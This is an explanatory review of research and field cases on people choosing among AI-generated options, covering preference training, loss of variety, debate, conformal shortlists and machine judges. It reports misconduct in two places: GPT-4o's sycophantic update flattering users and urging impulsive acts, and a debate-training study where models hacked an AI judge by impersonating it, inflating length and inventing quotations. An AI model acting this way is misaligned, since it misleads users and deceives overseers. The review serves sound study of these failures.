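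The paper on Hofstadter-Mobius loops cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. This figure does not show how much of the compliance came from preference training, because models also learn to follow instructions in other ways. Sharma and colleagues' result is better evidence about the cause, since the bias was already present in the picks. Lambert's textbook describes sycophancy as a prominent failure of current preference training and gives a GPT-4o update from April 2025 as an extreme case.

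This supports the marketing-world argument more directly than noisy scores do, because optimisation can exploit a consistent error. Agreement is not always an error, though. An assistant should go along with the traveller if she prefers the sea to the old town, but not if she believes her train leaves at nine when it leaves at eight. One possible remedy, which Lambert credits to a question from John Schulman, is to have someone other than the user judge the answers. That person has less reason to enjoy the agreement, but also knows less about what the user wanted.

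### Loss of variety

Training on people's picks can also make a model's options more alike. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues proposed *typicality bias* as a cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises this as annotators' tendency to favour answers that a model was already likely to produce before preference training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted their picks perfectly would therefore still favour conventional answers.

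Suppose a model tells three equally funny jokes about coffee with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose also that the reward for each joke includes a bonus of *t* times the logarithm of its original probability. Training then raises each probability to the power 1 + *t*/*w* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If *t* is twice *w*, the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. The chance that three requests all produce the same joke rises from 16% to 48%.

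Zhang and colleagues' remedy, *Verbalized Sampling*, is to ask the model for several options. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The method needs no further training, so it can work only if the model can still produce the less typical jokes.

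Measurements of how much variety is lost differ. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a study in which training on example answers preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. After preference training, all the answers had essentially the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA. This may not be a fault, because TruthfulQA asks mostly factual questions, for which the same answer every time may be right. The paper also mentions a stock character and setting, Elias and a lighthouse, that other researchers traced to 3,053 stories in one model's later training data. Some sameness therefore comes from the examples a model copies and would exist even if nobody had chosen among its answers.

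*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that answers to open-ended requests from real users were strikingly alike, both from one model and across different models. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor involving time, the answers supposedly fell into two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined those answers with several methods and found that they did not form two groups. They also objected to the original baseline, which compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained with a stricter baseline. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which contradicts the original conclusion that only changes to training would be enough. Schaeffer and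 colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models trained on examples can be either less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data, so the loss of variety is not inevitable. There is stronger evidence that preference training narrows a model's output, but that evidence is of little use in judging whether the options get worse. A model that offers three near-copies of an excellent plan has lost variety but not quality. This does not involve marketing worlds, but it leaves the selector with less to decide.

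### Retraining on what people picked

People's choices can shape later models even if no developer deliberately trains on them. People post the AI-generated pictures they like and discard the rest, and the posted ones end up in the training data for new models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a public dataset of Midjourney images that users had selected from sets of four.

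In their model of this process, the system draws *K* options independently, and a person picks one according to an extended Bradley–Terry rule. The probability of picking an option is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all *K* options. The next system learns to reproduce the picked options, and the process repeats.

For example, suppose a menu has two posters, each either busy or sparse, and people pick the busy one 75% of the time when they see one of each. If a share *y* of the system's posters are sparse, a menu has two sparse posters with probability *y*² and one of each with probability 2*y*(1 − *y*). People choose a sparse poster from every menu of the first kind and a quarter of the second, so the next system's share of sparse posters is *y*(1 + *y*)/2. The last column of the table shows what happens if half the training data in every round is the original posters,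 half of which were sparse.

| Round | Sparse posters, training on picks only | Sparse posters, with half original data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| 2 | 25.8% | 40.7% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 38.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 38.2% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A system trained only on picks converges to the options that scored highest at the start, and differences in score disappear. The improvement in each round is at least proportional to how much scores still vary, so it slows as the options become alike. When menus are very large, *t* rounds have exactly the same effect as preference training with *w* equal to 1/*t*. Four rounds would therefore have the same effect on the traveller's free afternoons as a *w* of 0.25 did.

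Some variety can survive under the theorem. If busy and sparse posters were equally popular, both would remain in their original proportions. Adding original data keeps the system from drifting too far if the picks make up a small enough share of the training data. That share can be larger when menus are smaller. The proof for training on picks alone also assumes that each system reproduces its training data perfectly.

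To test this on images, Ferbach and colleagues used a small image generator trained on ten classes of object. In each of ten rounds, it produced 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 of them, chosen by simulated picks. When the score was how much an image looked like an aeroplane, the generator came to produce almost nothing else. In a second test, the score was how confidently a classifier assigned an image to any of the ten classes. This score was not designed to favour any class, but the proportions still became more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real images kept the classes roughly balanced, and the average score still rose.

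No human picked anything in these experiments. Aeroplanes took over because the score rewarded them, so the selection process worked as designed. When people do the picking, retraining spreads what they value if they pick well, but it can also spread their oversights. For example, if they overlook the nightclub next to a hotel, the retrained system will suggest more hotels next to nightclubs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examined deliberate tampering with the picks and found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the system.

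People's tastes may also change as they get used to what a system offers, which Mitelut and colleagues simulated for a single person. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds this effect to the retraining model, so that people's picks change the system, which then changes their later picks. The results depend on where the system and people's tastes settle, and the paper proposes a method for choosing reference data that steers them towards a better outcome. It tests the method on small image and text generators, so it is still unknown how quickly real tastes adapt. If they do adapt, rising satisfaction with the posters would be weak evidence that nobody misses the sparse ones.

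## Experiments on helping people choose

Supporters of human choice often reply that people will have help judging the options. In Drexler's design, other models criticise each plan, and Christiano expected AI systems to point out flaws that people could then confirm. Developers can also offer fewer options, present the evidence, or try the options first.

### Shorter menus

Shortening a list of options makes it easier for people to choose but may remove the right answer. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that keeps the right answer on the list a chosen percentage of the time.

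Suppose an AI system gives each of five churches in Naples a probability of being the one in a traveller's photograph. Its developers want it to produce a shortlist that includes the right church 90% of the time. They take 99 photographs of churches they already know and record the probability the system gives to the right church in each. They use the tenth lowest of these probabilities, say 0.15, as a threshold. For a new photograph, the shortlist contains every church with a probability of at least 0.15.

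| Photograph | A | B | C | D | E | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | A |
| Partly hidden | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | A, B |
| Blurred | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 | A, B, C, D |

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability the system gives to its correct church is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It falls below the threshold only if it is among the lowest ten, which happens 10% of the time. This works even if the system's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor system will produce long lists.

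*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested such lists on 600 people, who gave 42,500 responses in three classification tasks. People were more accurate with the lists than without help or with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The researchers attribute this to conformal lists being shorter on average and to their length showing how unsure the system is. The lists did not make people consistently faster. On two of the three tasks, the system's top answer was right more often than the people it was helping, which fits the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis.

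The 90% is an average, and Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it may not match what a decision-maker needs. For example, the list could include the right church for 97.5% of easy photographs but only 60% of hard ones. If four-fifths of photographs are easy, the average is still 90%, but the list fails most often on the hard photographs, where the traveller most needs it.

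Short lists can also mislead when the system is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI model's top two answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance.

Conformal prediction also needs examples with known right answers. For hotels, developers might treat past travellers' bookings as the right answers, but the list would then keep the hotels people tend to pick, including poor choices such as a hotel next to a nightclub.

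### Machine shortlisting

A developer can instead have a second AI system, called a judge, score the options and show people only the best. Developers often check a judge by measuring how well its scores correlate with quality across many answers. That check can be very misleading, as an invented example shows.

| Request | Quality of three answers | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Train times | 80, 85, 90 | 90, 85, 80 |
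| A legal question | 20, 25, 30 | 30, 25, 20 |

Across all six answers the correlation is 0.96, because the judge correctly scores the answers about trains higher than the legal ones. But for each request, the judge picks the worst answer.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Picking the answer it scored highest improved on a random pick by 21% as much as a perfect judge would have. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different ones, and about two-thirds of comparisons between answers to the same request were ties.

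Asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement this way, compared with 21% when it scored the answers separately. But in a stricter test with four answers that accounted for the computation used, comparing every pair did worse than separate scoring. Using a stronger judge helped more, with GPT-5.2 achieving 69% of the possible improvement on a sample of 500 requests by scoring answers separately.

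Machine judges are better at removing bad options than at choosing among similar ones. Excluding ties, GPT-5's choices matched the reference scores in 98% of comparisons involving a deliberately unhelpful answer, but in only 68% of the others. In a pilot with 24 requests where one model wrote all four answers, the judge's picks achieved 2% of the possible improvement. The pilot is tiny, and all the reference scores are proxies for quality. Still, a traveller whose assistant drafts many plans and shows her the top three is in much the same position as the people in the pilot.

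A shortlist should also suit the people who choose from it. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) collected long lists of answers from nine language models and had AI judges rank them to find unusual answers that kept recurring. They then asked 25 people to choose answers to 12 questions, for a total of 300 choices. People chose the answer that judges with invented personalities ranked highest 37.3% of the time, and the answer that judges without them ranked highest 28.3% of the time.

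This difference was statistically significant, but the two groups of judges had the same favourite for 7 of the 12 questions, so it apparently comes from the other 5. The researchers also found that people chose answers from models with invented personalities about as often as chance would predict. They treat the exercise as a rough check. It measured whether people and AI judges liked the same answers, and such agreement is weak evidence that the shortlist contained good ones.

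### Criticism and debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. If so, a judge who could not find a flaw in a plan might still recognise it when the opposing system pointed it out.

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022, short debates did not improve judges' accuracy. In a 2023 experiment, debate worked better than a single adviser if the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting judges answer directly.

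In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19. Their 68 participants, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, first judged whether a claim was true. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, and judged the claim again. The single adviser was assigned the correct position about half the time.

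Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Non-experts chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others had a single adviser instead. People in one group judged a debate individually before discussing it.

| Experiment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
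|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate, before group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The single adviser hardly changed average accuracy because two large effects cancelled out. In Rahman and colleagues' data, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. In a debate, one side always argues for the right answer. Debate's advantage over the adviser was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points for sceptics, and the latter was not statistically significant.

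The increase from 41.3% to 57.6% that Carro and colleagues found was statistically significant, but it probably overstates how well people recognised the truth. Their accuracy began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that left them unsure would also have raised it. The final figure was 7.6 points above 50%, a difference that could be due to chance in a group of about 90 people. A larger group, who went on to discuss their debates, reached 63.0%, so guessing is less likely to explain the two groups' combined results.

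The discussion itself did not improve accuracy, which was 62.2% afterwards. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when weighted by confidence. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgements, so a selector could avoid some mistakes by declining to choose when unsure.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can undermine debate. Each of the 369 participants read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or framing that fixed attention on an early claim. These tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points, whether it was right or wrong. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a trick, and they were less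 likely than the others to choose that side.

The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect may be smaller in other debates. They also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But they used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

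Replacing the person with an AI judge has not reliably helped either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that the AI judges erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. Leike considered this the more serious kind of error.

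### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that people who receive a recommendation often either ignore it or fix on it and stop considering alternatives, and that explaining the recommendation does little to prevent this. He proposes *evaluative AI*, which, unlike a debater, gives evidence for and against each option the person is considering without arguing for any of them. For example, it would tell the traveller that one hotel has a roof terrace but is next to a nightclub, and that another is quiet but far from the station, without telling her which to book.

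Miller mentions an earlier remedy, which was to make people decide before they see the recommendation. This slightly reduced their reliance on wrong advice but did not significantly improve their performance, and people disliked it. Miller argues for his own proposal but does not test it in an experiment. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) applies the proposal to people who report illegal online content. It predicts that people helped in this way will make fewer mistakes than people given recommendations when the AI system is wrong, and will be about as accurate when it is right, though slower.

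*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports part of this. People checked facts in cases where an AI system had low confidence in its verdict. Some saw search results and the evidence the system had gathered, but not the verdict.

| Case | No AI help | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| AI verdict wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The improvement in the first row was statistically significant and the one in the second was not, so the evidence helped without doing measurable harm. Some other kinds of help raised accuracy more when the system was right but lowered it when the system was wrong, so they produced no overall gain. The experiment did not test Miller's full proposal, because it did not present evidence for and against each option.

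Recommendations can still work well when the AI system is much better at the task than the person. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing requests for a court to rule against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. The AI system was more accurate than unaided people on every legal requirement. People who saw its recommendations accepted some wrong ones but caught most of them. They gained more correct answers from good recommendations than they lost to bad ones.

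### Trial runs before commitment

None of this help reveals faults that appear only when someone carries out the plan, and asking people to read more carefully may not either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people received various prompts to think critically about AI-written plans and drafts. They were generally less accurate on the three tasks with planted errors than on the two without.

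Trying options before choosing gives the selector new information. In the earlier model with normally distributed errors, a selector's pick from ten options had an average true value of 1.09, compared with 1.54 for perfect judgement. If she tried every option and averaged each result with her first impression, the average value of her pick would rise to 1.26, assuming the trial's error was independent and as large as that of her first impression. If the trial's error were half as large and she weighted the two estimates by their accuracy, it would rise to 1.40.

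The experimental evidence is mostly indirect. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the AI agent's attempts were trial runs that took little effort. They identified the more helpful plan somewhat more often than people's preferences did, even though the agent was a poor stand-in for a person.

More realistic trials can reveal more but also cost more, as when Si and colleagues had experts carry out research ideas. A shorter pilot would be cheaper but might end before the problems appear, just as the traveller who tries the hotel on a Tuesday may not find out that the nightclub opens at weekends.

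### When training targets the helped selector

In these experiments, nobody had trained the proposer to overcome the help given to the person choosing. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with an AI judge in place of a person. They trained a language model to write solutions to maths problems, aiming for solutions that the judge, a weaker model, would accept as correct. In one version the judge saw only the solution, and in another it also saw objections from a critic. The critic was the same model as the proposer, with different instructions, and received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

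Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With the critic, the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on right answers raised accuracy to 77.3%, so the critic recovered a little under half of the difference between 72.6% and 77.3%.

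But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Telling it to be honest did not change what it learned. Kenton and colleagues got good results only after limiting the critic to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain subtle errors. They think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default.

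The experiments also included a judge that saw two solutions and chose the better one. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than it learned to exploit a judge that saw a single solution, so having a choice gave no protection. All these results come from maths problems and a machine judge, and people may have different weaknesses.

Machine shortlisting has the same problem, since Gao and colleagues found that answers get worse when a search optimizes too strongly for a model's score. A person choosing from the shortlist can correct this only if she notices faults that the machine missed. That is less likely if developers trained the machine on people's picks, because it will have learned to miss the same faults that people do.

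The 90% rate in conformal prediction holds only while new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If training changes the options, somebody has to reset the threshold using new examples with known answers. Even then, the method only keeps the right answer on the list and doesn't stop a more persuasive wrong answer from appearing beside it.

Evidence for and against each hotel protects a traveller less if the assistant that proposed the hotels also chooses the evidence. A hostile assistant can list only true facts and omit that a hotel's fire exits are blocked. The traveller is safer if the evidence comes from someone with no stake in her choice, provided that they think to check the exits.

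Trial runs don't help people choose well when the proposer has been trained to pass them. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, training a model to pass two easy tests led students to accept more faulty programs, even though the students could run tests of their own. A trial is more informative if the proposer cannot prepare for it.

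## What has been observed where people choose among AI proposals at work

People in an experiment usually lose little by choosing badly. At work, a doctor who chooses the wrong treatment plan can injure a patient, and an engineer who approves a faulty change can break a product that customers depend on. Records of such choices show what people do when the result matters, but they rarely show whether people chose well, because usually nobody carries out the rejected option or assigns professionals at random to different ways of choosing.

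### Radiotherapy plans

A radiotherapy plan specifies how much radiation each part of a patient's body will receive. A good plan gives the tumour a high dose and spares the organs around it, but these aims conflict, so two sound plans for the same patient can differ. In 2021 McIntosh and colleagues reported on a machine-learning system that made plans for prostate cancer. According to *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*, a review of the field, blinded evaluators judged 89% of the machine's plans acceptable and preferred them to human-made plans in 72% of direct comparisons. The median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 hours to 47.

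Physicians first chose between plans in a simulation. Later their choice determined a patient's treatment, and they then chose the machine's plans 21% less often, although those plans had passed expert review and scored better on quantitative measures. (The review does not specify whether this is a relative fall or one in percentage points, but it makes little difference. From a starting rate of 80%, the first would mean 63% and the second 59%.)

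The review concludes that simulated tests may not predict whether clinicians will accept a system once patient care is at risk. The reason is less clear. Physicians who have to answer for complications may prefer plans that resemble those they have used before, which would make the simulation the better guide to quality. But they may also examine both plans more carefully when a patient is about to receive one, and notice faults that the measures miss. The real choices would then be the better guide. The later patients may also have had cancers that suited the human planners. Other physicians could judge the later plans as an exercise, to separate the effect of the stakes from that of the mix of patients. Even then, nobody could be sure who had chosen well, because no patient can receive both plans.

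A small study of throat cancer found a similar pattern. Van Bruggen, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *A blinded clinical study*, trained a deep-learning system on data from 60 patients and let a technologist adjust its plans for up to two hours. Teams that included a physician, a physicist and a technologist then compared these plans with manual ones without knowing which were which. They preferred the machine's plan for all ten patients in a retrospective study, but for only five of eight in a prospective one. Distrust of machines probably doesn't explain the difference, since both comparisons were blinded. Chance could, because if the two studies were alike, all three rejections would fall among the eight prospective patients about 7% of the time.

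The choice also matters less if both plans are good. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* found that machine-made plans fell within the variation between human investigators. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways* describes a clinical trial of machine planning for brachytherapy, in which doctors implant radioactive seeds in the prostate. Unlike the preference studies, this trial measured results after doctors had carried out the plans, recording the dose at implantation and again 30 days later. The machine's plans took significantly less time to make than manual ones and did no worse on dose, though dose is only a proxy for a cure.

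### Votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) collects choices on a much larger scale, with much less at stake for the person choosing. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the one she finds more helpful, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, so beating a strong rival raises a rating more than beating a weak one. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them.

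Some AI companies had a way to improve their ratings without improving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Hiding the low scores violates the Bradley–Terry calculation's assumption of an unbiased sample. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private versions on the real site and found that a company can gain an advantage even if the versions are identical.

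Luck alone is unlikely to produce a gain as large as 100 points. A score based on 1,000 votes against evenly matched rivals is typically off by about 11 points, so the best of ten identical models would score about 17 points too high. A gain of 100 points requires either far fewer votes or versions that really differ in how much voters like them. If the versions differ, most of the published one's rating reflects a real preference among voters, but its rank depends partly on how many versions the company was able to try. Trying many versions is also a form of optimisation pressure, since it amounts to best-of-*n* with whole models as the options and the public as the judge.

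Voters may also respond to how an answer looks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard. A vote for a neatly formatted answer does not show whether the voter liked the content or the headings. Showing voters the same content in two layouts would separate the effect of layout from that of content. Comparing votes with correctness on requests that have known answers would be even more useful, because a voter who asks about something she doesn't know may never find out that she preferred the wrong answer.

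### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's users also judge its answers by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that used this feedback as a reward in training, and which OpenAI later withdrew. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update also included other changes, such as to the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

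OpenAI's staff had conflicting evidence when deciding whether to release the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to release the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday 25 April 2025, recognised a problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

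A bigger trial of the same kind might not have helped. It would have measured users' immediate reactions more precisely, but users may well press thumbs-up when the model applauds their impulsive plans, and the trial would then count that harm in the update's favour. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The testers had only a few vague doubts, but those doubts concerned the actual problem. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

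The thumbs data may have been only a small part of the cause. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same update without that data, and its account includes no such comparison. The account also doesn't include what happened to users who acted on the model's encouragement, so the harm they suffered is unknown.

### Code review at one company

Software engineers usually propose changes to a program as *pull requests*, which colleagues can review before the changes become part of the product. The reviewer considers only one proposal, and approves it, comments on it or turns it down. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer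 within a year.

Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%.

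| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With written comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

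It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures don't cover undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. People may also have saved their attention for the changes that needed it, in which case approving the rest quickly did little harm. To test this, the company would have to assign similar changes at random to human or automated review and follow both groups long enough for slower problems to appear.

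The number of merged pull requests had become a target, but engineers do not appear to have met it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by about 1.46 times, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company. These figures do not measure the value of the extra code. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains.

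AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Part of that time is waiting, so the difference doesn't show that AI-written code is harder to read, but the company saved no time at this step.

### 722 mathematical manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports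 that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. Mathematicians then had to choose which results to read and decide whether to believe them.

If checking a manuscript took an expert one week, checking all of the roughly 700 that OpenAI published would take about 14 years of expert time. Even deciding what to read was hard. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut calls it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven notable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes one mathematician who dismissed some texts as AI slop and another who thought the papers he saw cited other people's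 work better.

Mathematics ought to be an easier field in which to choose among AI proposals, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. For the rest, readers have to follow the argument themselves. A Lean proof also does not guarantee that the written paper is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. People who read a paper because its result has a Lean proof may therefore be reading an argument that the computer never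 checked.

Within a day of publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found the error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody outside the company could have checked the rest in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious.

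A random sample would give a better estimate of the error rate than the faults that happen to come to light. If experts randomly picked 60 of the manuscripts without Lean proofs, checked them thoroughly and found serious errors in three, the error rate among all such manuscripts would probably be between 1% and 14%. That estimate would help mathematicians decide how far to rely on a result they had not checked, though it would not identify the other faulty manuscripts. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show how selective the company had been.

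Experts can review a smaller batch of results more quickly. When OpenAI published an earlier paper of nearly 250 pages, experts went through it in detail within days, according to Scientific American. They found that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them.

### Battle plans in seconds

The US Air Force has tested AI systems that propose *courses of action*, which are plans for achieving a military objective. In the DASH-2 trial in the summer of 2025, the task was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports Major General Robert Claude as saying that AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. That is roughly 400 times as many plans per minute. But he said that not all the AI plans were viable and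 that their errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target in cloudy weather.

The Air Force's own release was more positive. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also had faults. The release adds that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours for one problem, so in practice another program would have to choose which ones she sees.

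A third trial, DASH-3, took place in September 2025. The official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), states that AI tools produced plans up to 90% faster than traditional methods. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% of the best tool's plans.

The comparison slightly overstates the winning tool's advantage, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. If seven tools each wrote 30 plans and all had a true viability rate of 85%, the best would still score about 93% on average, by luck. Such luck can't explain most of the gap between 97% and 48%, but the conditions of the trial might. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026)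 that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff also had to work with unclassified substitutes for their usual data, while the company behind the best tool had converted all the briefing material into a form that its software could use. Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

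Henley also reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 involved cloud, so the 97% may be weak evidence that the tools had stopped making that kind of mistake.

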